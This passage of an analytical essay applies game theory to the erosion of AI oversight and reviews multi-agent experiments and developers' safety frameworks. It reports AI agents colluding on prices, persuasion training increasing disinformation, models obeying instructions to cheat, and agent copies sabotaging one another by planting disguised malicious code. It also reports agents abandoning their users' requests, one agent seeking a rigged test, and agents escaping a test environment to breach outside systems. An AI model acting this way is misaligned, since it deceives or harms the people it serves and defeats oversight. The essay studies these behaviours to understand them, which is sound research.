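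Suppose a bank's risk committee can have human reviewers decide every loan, have AI decide the routine ones, or have AI decide them all. The committee values these arrangements at 5, 8 and 0 a year. It would like the mixed arrangement best, but choosing it would give the next decision to the department that runs the AI, which would automate everything a year later. The committee would then get 8 in the first year and 0 in every year after that.

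Let *δ* again be the weight of next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping human reviewers permanently is worth 5/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 8 if *δ* is above 0.375. A patient committee therefore rejects a reform it would otherwise welcome. A committee whose members expect to leave within the year accepts it, and the bank ends up with no human review. If the committee could keep a veto under the mixed arrangement, it could accept the reform and get 8 every year.

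This partly answers the reply, because the rules and the people who control them both change during the game. But the modeller still has to list every possible arrangement at the start, along with who would be in charge under each.

### Rules that compete

Rules can also spread without foresight, because the firms that use them do well. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies this idea to firms in which people and AI agents work together. Within each firm, two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets one year in jail if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets three years.

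Under one possible rule, a player who defects gets extra jail time equal to a fixed penalty times the number of defections on their record. Once the extra time exceeds a year, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. With a penalty of 0.4 years, this takes three recorded defections. The alternatives are two informal rules, including tit for tat, that players can follow without central enforcement.

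Harré gives each rule a score that rises with what people and AIs achieve under it and with how well they complement each other, and falls with the cost of monitoring and enforcement. Rules with above-average scores then spread through replicator dynamics. Suppose the penalties bring a firm results worth 10 at a cost of 4, while tit for tat brings results worth 8 at a cost of 1. Tit for tat scores 7 and the penalties score 6, so tit for tat spreads, although firms achieve less under it. Human oversight could decline in the same way if it cost a firm more than it brought in, however much harm it prevented outside the firm, because the score includes only effects inside the firm.

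This model lets institutions change only by switching among a fixed set of rules. In one of Harré's own case studies, however, people wrote new rules. In 2016, the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN's community also developed stronger ways to hold the organisation to account. A replicator equation can describe how new rules spread, but not how people invent them.

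### Players that merge, split or appear

A game-theoretic model can allow the number of players to change. Greif and Laitin count this number among the parameters of a game, so it can be a quasi-parameter if the players' own conduct changes it. It can also decide the outcome. In the earlier example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs, two firms keep their workers but three replace them all, so a regulator who broke up one of the two firms to increase competition would cause the layoffs. To predict changes in the number of firms, a modeller would need a rule for when firms merge or split, perhaps based on how much each would save.

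New kinds of player are harder to model, and Genoa had several. Families joined by contract and took a common surname, usually that of the most powerful clan. By the fifteenth century, about thirty of these groups dominated the city. The commoners, whom the clans had recruited as followers, became a political faction. The clans deliberately created another player in 1194, when they agreed, under pressure from the Emperor, to hire an outsider each year as podestà. He brought his own soldiers and would side against any clan that tried to take over. He received his high wage only at the end of a successful term, so he had no interest in letting one clan win.

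Greif and Laitin describe this part of the story in prose. Their illustrative formal model has two players throughout, and only the reward for cooperation changes. Somebody could write a separate game for each stage of Genoese history, with the right players in each, but we could not predict from the first game that the commoners would be players in the third.

AI agents could make this much more common. If an agent makes exact copies of itself, the modeller only has to count them. Modelling is harder if the copies learn different goals from different work, or if several agents share a memory and begin to act as one, because the modeller then needs to know how goals divide and combine. If uploads split into modules and recombine with parts of other minds, as Bostrom describes, there may be no lasting individual to receive the payoffs.

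### Goals that the process shapes

People's goals also changed in both cities. Genoese clans taught their members to put the clan first, while Venice's rules arguably encouraged people to think of themselves as Venetians. Greif and Laitin treat such identities as quasi-parameters too. A modeller can add an equation for how preferences change, and with the right equation the model might predict behaviour quite well, but it would be harder to judge whether the result is a failure.

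Suppose that human review adds 2 to the price of a loan and is worth 3 to the borrower, so borrowers lose 1 if it disappears. Twenty years later, borrowers who have only ever known automated lending value review at 1, so they are better off by 1 without it. A deal to keep the reviewers would therefore have helped borrowers by the old preferences but hurt them by the new ones. The definition of a bargaining failure depends on what the parties prefer, but it does not specify which year's preferences to use. Borrowers' preferences may have changed because they learned that they never needed reviewers, or because they forgot what reviewers did for them.

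Sahoo worries about the opposite problem, that AI systems' goals will stay fixed while people's goals change. Suppose governments build the values of 2026 into the AI systems that allocate resources. By 2050 people may have changed their minds about what matters, and they may no longer be able to correct the systems. The systems would then be real examples of the agents with fixed goals that critics regard as an artificial assumption of the early theory, and those fixed goals would cause the harm.

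### Agents made of agents

In most of the games so far, a loan firm is a single player, but it is also a collection of managers and reviewers with their own goals. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, Kulveit sets out what a theory of agents made up of other agents should do. It should represent a firm and its employees as the same type of object, an agent with something like beliefs and goals. It should also be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases in which the larger agent gains agency at the expense of the smaller ones, such as when a company tries to make its employees more loyal.

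Game theory has models of voting, contracts and coalitions, but they usually produce a decision or an agreement rather than another agent. Kulveit does not accept a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is a different type of object from an agent. Claude made the same point in the dialogue, observing that players, coalitions and games are usually different types of object in game theory.

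Kulveit mentions two approaches that come closer. Cartesian Frames, a mathematical framework by Scott Garrabrant, handles actions better than beliefs or goals. Active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience, treats nearly everything as a belief, which Kulveit likes because it describes all the levels in the same terms. Harré uses another candidate, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides a change in average performance into the effects of selection between groups and selection within them. This gives the same measure at every level, but the equation contains no beliefs or goals, so it would not satisfy Kulveit either.

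A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* agreed that systems of several agents are important but was not fully convinced by the hierarchy. The reviewer preferred to ask when a group of agents counts as a single agent, and suggested a simple test. Under this test, a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. For example, two agents might each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. An agent may have a good reason to flip, such as believing that the other will anticipate any definite choice. But no goal could make two flips the single best plan for the pair, because some pair of definite choices would always do at least as well. Two agents that both flip therefore have intent separately but not together, while a pair that makes definite choices can count as one agent.

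The reviewer called this model extremely simplistic and thought that a full theory would first need a better account of single agents. Kulveit anticipates this kind of doubt with an analogy. Before the 1940s, knowledge about conflict was scattered across military manuals, gambling and ethics, and few people expected mathematics to unify it, but game theory did. The analogy is encouraging, but it does not show that a theory of nested agents can be found.

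Not every structural failure requires a model in which institutions, players and goals change. If competition forces every firm to cut its costs or close, its managers' beliefs make little difference, and treating the firm as one player is good enough. The inside of the firm matters more when its board sincerely wants careful review but its reviewers, under pressure from their managers, spend ten seconds on each loan. A principal-agent model can represent that conflict. A firm that, over the years, hires and promotes people who see nothing wrong with ten-second reviews is harder to represent this way.

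### Can a modeller make a game out of anything?

These extensions invite the opposite objection, that a modeller who can change the players, options, payoffs and goals can fit a game to any outcome after the fact. For example, the modeller could give each player a payoff of 1 for whatever it actually did and 0 for everything else. What happened would then be an equilibrium, but the model would not explain any of it.

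Repeated games have a less obvious version of the problem. By the folk theorem, which resembles Tennenholtz's theorem about programs, patient players can sustain a very large number of outcomes in the same game. The same behaviour can also remain an equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. Greif and Laitin accept that game theory therefore does not predict how behaviour will change when a parameter does, and that it is not enough to analyse institutions. They also knew what had happened in Genoa and Venice when they chose which quasi-parameters to examine.

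Greif and Laitin made riskier predictions about two modern countries. In Nigeria, they expected politics to remain divided along tribal lines. A group that could show it was different from its neighbours might win its own state and a share of the oil revenue, and the original three regions had become 36 states by 1999. In Estonia, they expected the division between Estonians and Russian speakers to weaken over the long term, because Russian speakers had good reasons to learn Estonian and join the majority. Politics might then divide by class instead. To their credit, they explained why the two countries should differ, but they gave no date for the change in Estonia, so it is hard to say when that prediction would have been wrong.

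Theories of structural failure can also be too vague to test. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a "capability–control gap" as the capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to control it. They admit that this is only shorthand until someone finds a common unit for the two quantities, and that a widening gap would not by itself prove that control was inadequate. Without a common unit, the formula is compatible with any course of events. The claim that institutions drift has the same problem unless it specifies which institutions will drift, in what direction and roughly how fast.

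To escape the charge, a model needs inputs that do not come from the outcome it explains, and it has to rule out a plausible outcome. The detection example could pass this test. Before any firm had broken the rule, a regulator could plant violations to measure the chance of detection and use firms' accounts to estimate the gain from a violation. The model then predicts almost no violations until the expected fine falls below the gain, and then many at once. A slow, steady rise from the first period would count against it.

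Firms that went on obeying in the 25th period would be a harder case. Greif and Laitin's theory allows for this, because firms might not have noticed how poor the reviewers had become. That is quite plausible, but it could also be used to explain almost any delay. The modeller would have to specify beforehand how long firms take to notice, perhaps by asking them how likely they think they are to get caught.

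A model can also be useful because it leads to a recommendation that a simpler method would not. Anyone who extrapolated from 17 periods of perfect compliance would leave the rule alone, or even cut the number of reviewers. A one-period game with a fixed chance of detection would support a larger fine if compliance looked doubtful. Only the version with a quasi-parameter gives a reason to spend money on practice for reviewers while nobody is breaking the rule. A regulator could try the larger fine in some regions and the practice in others. If the rule did not last longer where reviewers had practised, the extra equation would have been a mistake.

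## Experiments with AI agents in groups

Researchers can test theories about how rules fail by putting AI agents in a game, a market or a firm and recording what they do. These tests are easier to run than real-world ones, because few regulators would let a rule fail for the sake of an experiment. Most of the experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can also write programs and send each other messages.

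### Programs written by language models

Program equilibrium requires players that understand the programs they read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can do this, using 239 programs from a public collection of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name.

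Two agents this good at reading each other could still fairly often fail to cooperate. If both are willing to cooperate, and each has an independent 88 percent chance of recognising this in the other, both will do so about 77 percent of the time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs as in the loan game. After each ten-round match, each copy could study the other's program and write a new one. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The copies told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

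A simulation of replicator dynamics then used the average payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative and the deceptive types could each form a stable population. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid and lose points when an opponent takes coins of their colour. Plain payoff maximizers took over the whole population in this game. Competition therefore selected for maximizers only in the second game, although the same model wrote all the programs.

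Only the submitted code was readable, not the models that wrote it. Each program committed the model that wrote it for ten rounds, after which the model could replace it with a quite different one. Programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first match, and later ones relied more on the opponent's past play, as in any repeated game. AI systems can evidently use readable programs as intermediaries, but this is a weaker kind of transparency than being able to read the systems themselves.

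In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced the programs with short documents in plain English. One player can split a sum equally with another or keep all of it. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which of these the first player's strategy implies. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share only with those who would share in return. Always keeping the money came last, because only the strategy of always sharing gave it anything.

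If two players each share only with players who share, both sharing and both keeping the money are consistent outcomes. Formal programs need Löb's theorem or a carefully designed simulation to settle which one occurs, but the language model simply judged that they would share. However, a model can misread a strategy. Glass also made lying impossible, because the model carries out whatever each document says, whereas a real firm could publish one policy and follow another.

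### The same payoffs, described differently

Much of the theory also assumes that each agent has one fixed set of goals. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this assumption from 15 models and 1,535 high-stakes stories, each built around a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision.

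To write the stories, Cobben and colleagues started from a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks and used a language model to identify those that fitted a game. The model classified only 604 of them, or 37.5 percent, as involving several actors responding to each other, and matched each of these to three different games on average. That average is probably high, because the researchers had instructed the model to be inclusive. But the ambiguity matters in practice, since different games call for different remedies.

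Each model played both sides of each story once, without communicating. The table shows how often the players reached the highest total payoff, averaged over the models.

| Game | The difficulty | Highest total payoff reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player gains by defecting | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one | 47% |
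| Stag Hunt | Cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option without talking | 80% |
| No Conflict | None | 100% |

The overall figure was 61 percent, but the models differed widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 percent of stories and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent. More capable models did not consistently do better.

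When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. An agent with fixed goals should make the same choice whether the payoffs are written out or only implied by the story. When given only the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, without a story, the models defected 91 percent of the time. This second change is easier to reconcile with fixed goals, because removing a story can also remove people the model might want to protect. Still, describing a situation as a game seems to make some models play more selfishly, so a game-theoretic description may partly cause the behaviour it predicts.

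Cobben and colleagues also changed the rules by telling the models about institutions that might help. A trusted mediator who recommended moves raised the success rate by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, messages between the players raised from 6 to 26 percent the share of games in which neither gave way, and contracts raised it to 38 percent. Models often drove straight when they had been led to expect the other side to swerve.

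These results come from games in which two players in identical positions each move once. The measure of success includes only the two players' payoffs, so a bargain between two firms that harms their customers could count as a success.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

The models in these stories did not learn from their results, whereas a firm in a market would keep whatever sold best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such selection affects honesty. They used two small models, versions of Qwen and Llama with about 8 billion parameters each, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities and chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version of the training, the writing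 model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

Training generally made the models more persuasive and less honest. In the clearest case, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 percent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

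The absolute rates of dishonesty were often low, and dishonesty did not always rise with success. With one kind of training, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, although its sales hardly improved. Llama's posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version 56 percent of the time. El and Zou did not repeat this check for elections or social media.

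This is fairly good evidence that selection can weaken a standard without anyone intending it, which is the mechanism behind the competitive erosion of oversight. It is weaker evidence about competition between firms. During training, each model competed only with its own other drafts, so no rival responded to what it did. The audience saw the messages but not the facts behind them, and could not return a product or sue. The experiment also had no human reviewers, so it could not test whether competition removes them.

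AI agents that face rivals may avoid competing. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold the same goods at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut each other until the price falls to cost. The agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they were given a private channel. Without one, they watched public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

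Models of erosion generally assume that firms compete hard. Colluding agents might be under less pressure to cut their reviewers, but they would also have less reason to keep reviewers to please customers. Even without collusion, AI agents may not behave like the firms in economic models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in auctions where both buyers and sellers name prices, markets of language models settled less reliably at the price where supply meets demand than markets of people do.

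Many market experiments with AI agents use only two agents and a fixed trading procedure, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026). The survey also cites an experiment in which only strict enforcement curbed collusion, so the result of a market experiment depends partly on which institutions the researchers include.

### People who delegate to machines

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how delegating tasks to machines affects people's honesty. In the first experiments, participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. The honest share fell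 to about 50 percent when they picked example data for the machine to learn from, and to about 15 percent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and people choosing at random would have picked it 14 percent of the time. But the pattern held when the researchers looked at the size of the numbers reported. Vague instructions seem to let people cheat without spelling it out. They did not make people more likely to delegate, since about half of those who had a choice did so, whichever method was offered.

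In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from the models than from the human agents. But across this task and one about declaring income for tax, the models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent, even though obeying earned them more. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective remedy.

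Williamson's model of control loss treats any departure from the original instruction as waste. Here, the human agents who disobeyed protected others, including the charity that received the tax. A long chain of obedient machines could preserve its owner's intent perfectly and still be worse for everyone else than a chain with a few people who might refuse.

The four models that Köbis and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The die-roll task paid at most 60 cents, and each task involved a single handover. Other experiments suggest that delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people behave more prosocially in a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language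 models in social interactions*, people were about equally generous whether the other player had chosen to let a language model decide or the model had been assigned at random.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Delegated Misalignment* that delegation between models increased the completion of harmful tasks for four of six models and reduced it for the other two.

### A consultancy staffed by agents

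Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a single agent with an organisation of agents running on the same model to find out whether agents that behave well separately also behave well together. In ten scenarios, the organisation was a consultancy with managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. Each of these scenarios was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted to raise its profit margins; in the real case, Countrywide Financial had done so through discriminatory lending. In two more scenarios, a team of coding agents built a news recommender and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

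With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served their clients better than single agents did, but less ethically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancy's proposals scored 0.48 lower for ethics than those of single agents. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also rated the organisations' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents.

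Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore ethical concerns that were not in their instructions. When some agents objected, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from agents that had gone along with the plan. Coding agents that reviewed each other's work tended to run the existing tests and approve it.

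This is a small delegation cascade in which nobody had a hidden agenda and no rival firm applied pressure. Calling it a game would add little, because the agents shared the goal of serving the client. The cascade also resembles the processes Critch had in mind, because the work continued without any agent that refused. Shen and colleagues varied the size, structure and roles of the consultancy across 90 versions, but this did not greatly change the gap.

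Changing the model had a larger effect. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank to about 0.05 in the consultancy and 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The researchers found no general gap with two OpenAI models, one of which was bad at working in an organisation. Groups therefore do not necessarily behave worse than their members, but a developer who improves a single agent cannot assume that every organisation built from it will improve too.

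### From 10 agents to 80

Anthropic tested larger groups by having teams of 10 to 80 coding agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and proposed changes for the others to accept. The fraction of proposals that entered the final code fell as teams grew, most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, those two models opened 876 and 980 proposals but did not complete most of them, often because the changes conflicted.

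Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and completed most of its proposals. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, even those made by teams with high completion rates.

Groups of agents also lost information. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the facts all four shared pointed to the wrong answer. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time and groups of other models between 17 and 36 percent, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This is close to the loss of information Williamson described, and again the agents had no conflict of interest.

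Copies of a model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. In one experiment, agents competed for limited computing capacity by running programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. They made 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Game theory describes this kind of overuse well, but in many of its models players experiment or make mistakes independently of each other, and copies tend not to act that independently.

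Bargaining theory is more useful for another of Anthropic's experiments, in which three copies of a model had to convert the same program into three different languages. The copies did not know about each other at first and soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They began locking each other out and planting malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

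In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the program. The losing agents then abandoned their users' requests. The conflict ended peacefully, as the Center on Long-Term Risk would hope, but two of the three users lost out under a procedure the agents had invented. One agent also looked for a test that would appear neutral but favour its own language. Critch's worry about machines that cooperate without people applies even when the machines are not hostile, and these agents were trying to behave well.

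### Fifty simulated years in two days

In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) tried to study slower change by simulating a technology firm in nine eras from 1990 to 2040. In each era, a language model played the staff who proposed new lines of business, a critic who attacked the proposals, and the chief executive who chose one. A judge scored the decision and wrote lessons for the next era. Ghosh ran four versions of the firm in two days.

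In one version, the critic set numerical tests that every project had to pass before anyone built anything. The firm ran small pilots for fifty simulated years and never made a product. It also had the highest average score for the eras up to 2020, because the scoring rewarded discipline and did not measure progress. Its written lessons were all about testing procedure, and it changed its business at only three of eight opportunities. The other three firms wrote lessons about markets, buyers or technology, and changed their businesses at every opportunity.

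This looks like the self-reinforcing kind of institution that Greif and Laitin describe, but four runs that differed in several ways cannot show what caused it. The same model played the staff and the judge, and its training data covered what happened between 1990 and 2020. Scores rose over time in every run, but so did signs that the firm was using hindsight. The three later runs probably also had access to records of the first. The firm accumulated lessons, but nobody in it retired or forgot how to do a job, because the same model played everyone from 1990 to 2040.

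Short experiments are good for disproving general claims, such as the claim that safe agents always make a safe organisation. They also let researchers compare two rules under the same conditions, which historians of Genoa cannot do. They are much less useful for predicting whether an effect will build up over time. In the earlier example of reviewers who lose practice, researchers who stopped the experiment after ten periods would have concluded that the rule worked perfectly.

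Researchers also decide who takes part, what the agents can do and how to score the result. The customers in El and Zou's experiment could not form a consumer group, and Shen and colleagues' consultancy could not lobby to change the law it was supposed to obey. Longer runs would not remove these limits unless the agents could bring in new participants and change the rules.

A better experiment on the erosion of oversight might tie the budget of a firm's reviewers to how many faults they caught in the previous round. New reviewers would learn only from their predecessors' notes, and the researchers would plant faults to measure how well review still worked. This would test whether checking decays in an organisation of AI agents. But people can take years to lose a skill, and running the simulation faster would not shorten that time.

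## Observations of deployed AI and its developers

AI developers publish their safety policies, and some publish figures on the work they hand to AI, so we can look for the three dynamics in what they have done. Causes are harder to identify because, outside the laboratory, we can't rerun events with one rule changed. A developer that weakens a promise might be reacting to a rival, a new law or the cost of computing, or it might have changed its mind about the danger, and its own explanation is only one piece of evidence.

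### Safety frameworks and rivals' conduct

Frontier safety frameworks are company policies that set out which capabilities would make an AI model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. Successive versions show how the companies' promises have changed.

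Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. By May 2025, the policy had a broader exception in a footnote, which said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, since the extra risk from Anthropic's models would then be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar clause, adopted in April 2025. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, announce the change, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

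Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The earlier version had implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now presents the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models, as recommendations for the whole industry that it can't commit to alone. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

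Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. The old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if rivals did not match them. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The policies lead to similar conduct when developers can see what the others are doing, but to different conduct when they can't.

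The old policy was roughly like the trusting institutions that Critch and colleagues modeled, and the new one is closer to their suspicious institutions. In their model, two suspicious institutions cooperate only if each can inspect the other thoroughly. The change could therefore help if developers became much easier to inspect, but Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether the new policy's conditions apply.

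One of those conditions concerns competitors that have, or will soon have, a model able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If all of them can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay its own models if necessary. The commitment lapses if even one competitor cannot make that case, much as one firm could end the arrangement among the ten firms with reviewers.

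Anthropic also promises to delay as needed if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This condition offers a test of its explanation that it dropped the implied promise to pause because of competition. If that is the reason, a clear lead should make Anthropic more cautious, and going ahead without a strong safety case despite that lead would make the explanation less convincing.

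Google's position has changed less. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem because one developer's precautions do much less good if others do not adopt them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the same argument about certain safeguards. It also lets Google consider what other public models can do when judging whether a risk is acceptable, because one more model adds little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one could lower the standard for all without anyone breaking a rule. But an outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the 2026 update improved the framework overall, partly by raising a security standard, although the framework still relies on Google's own judgment.

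These documents show weaker promises about the future but not weaker oversight today. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others do not, had not yet arisen. The replicator model, in which firms that keep oversight lose ground to those that drop it, does not describe this well. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better, because what firms expect of each other can decide whether they race.

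Competition is a plausible cause of Anthropic's decision to ease its safety restrictions, and its executives have cited it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". But Williams and Freund report two other reasons, both of which would also have applied to a monopolist. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The person who led the revision also said that some of the highest security standards were impossible to meet.

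How much Anthropic gave up is also debatable. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether earlier statements had implied that it would pause alone. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and they would rather Anthropic be open about this than make a promise it would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent.

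Law may affect these policies too. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices align with requirements in California and the European Union. Legal duties might let companies drop voluntary promises that duplicate them, but those duties also limit how far competition can weaken safeguards.

### Restraint by competitors

OpenAI added safeguards in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies' systems. It disclosed the incident in July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices and began rewriting its framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new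 monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

In September, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time in *Path to Astra*, which required stronger safeguards. Later that month, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.

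If the overhead applies to all of a developer's computing, a fixed budget buys only about 83 percent as much other work (1/1.2). In a simple model of selection, rivals that avoid this cost should gain an advantage. The incident probably changed OpenAI's beliefs about the risk, which could make the cost worthwhile. The monitoring may also partly be ordinary security, since the agents had entered OpenAI's own systems. In that case, OpenAI would have a reason to pay for it whatever its rivals did, so it would not be a social dilemma. A few months is too short to tell whether the monitoring will last.

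Developers and their employees also asked for help slowing down together. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single developer from slowing down. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and the company endorsed it in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

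Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison explains why a company might support limits on itself, since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It leaves out the employees, who wrote a letter asking the government to change the game from outside. A modeller can add the government as a player, but someone who knew only the two-player game would not have known to add the employees. The letter is also weak evidence of restraint, because the employees asked for the ability to slow down and committed nobody to doing so.

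Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman told staff OpenAI might slow down and seek coordination with its rivals, but that antitrust law could be an obstacle. Critch's fictional boards had the same problem. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to pace the technology at all, and that getting every leading developer to agree on how to do it will be even harder.

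One difficulty is deciding what to measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that perplexity is an average per token, or piece of text, and that developers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

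Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their errors per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, so only the second model would seem to have reached that range. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. But developers would have to agree on such details before any could verify that the others were keeping to a limit.

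Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in his late November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

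The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. A small effect is not surprising, because smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at other companies continue during the delay. It also fits Gan's result for a lab that slows alone.

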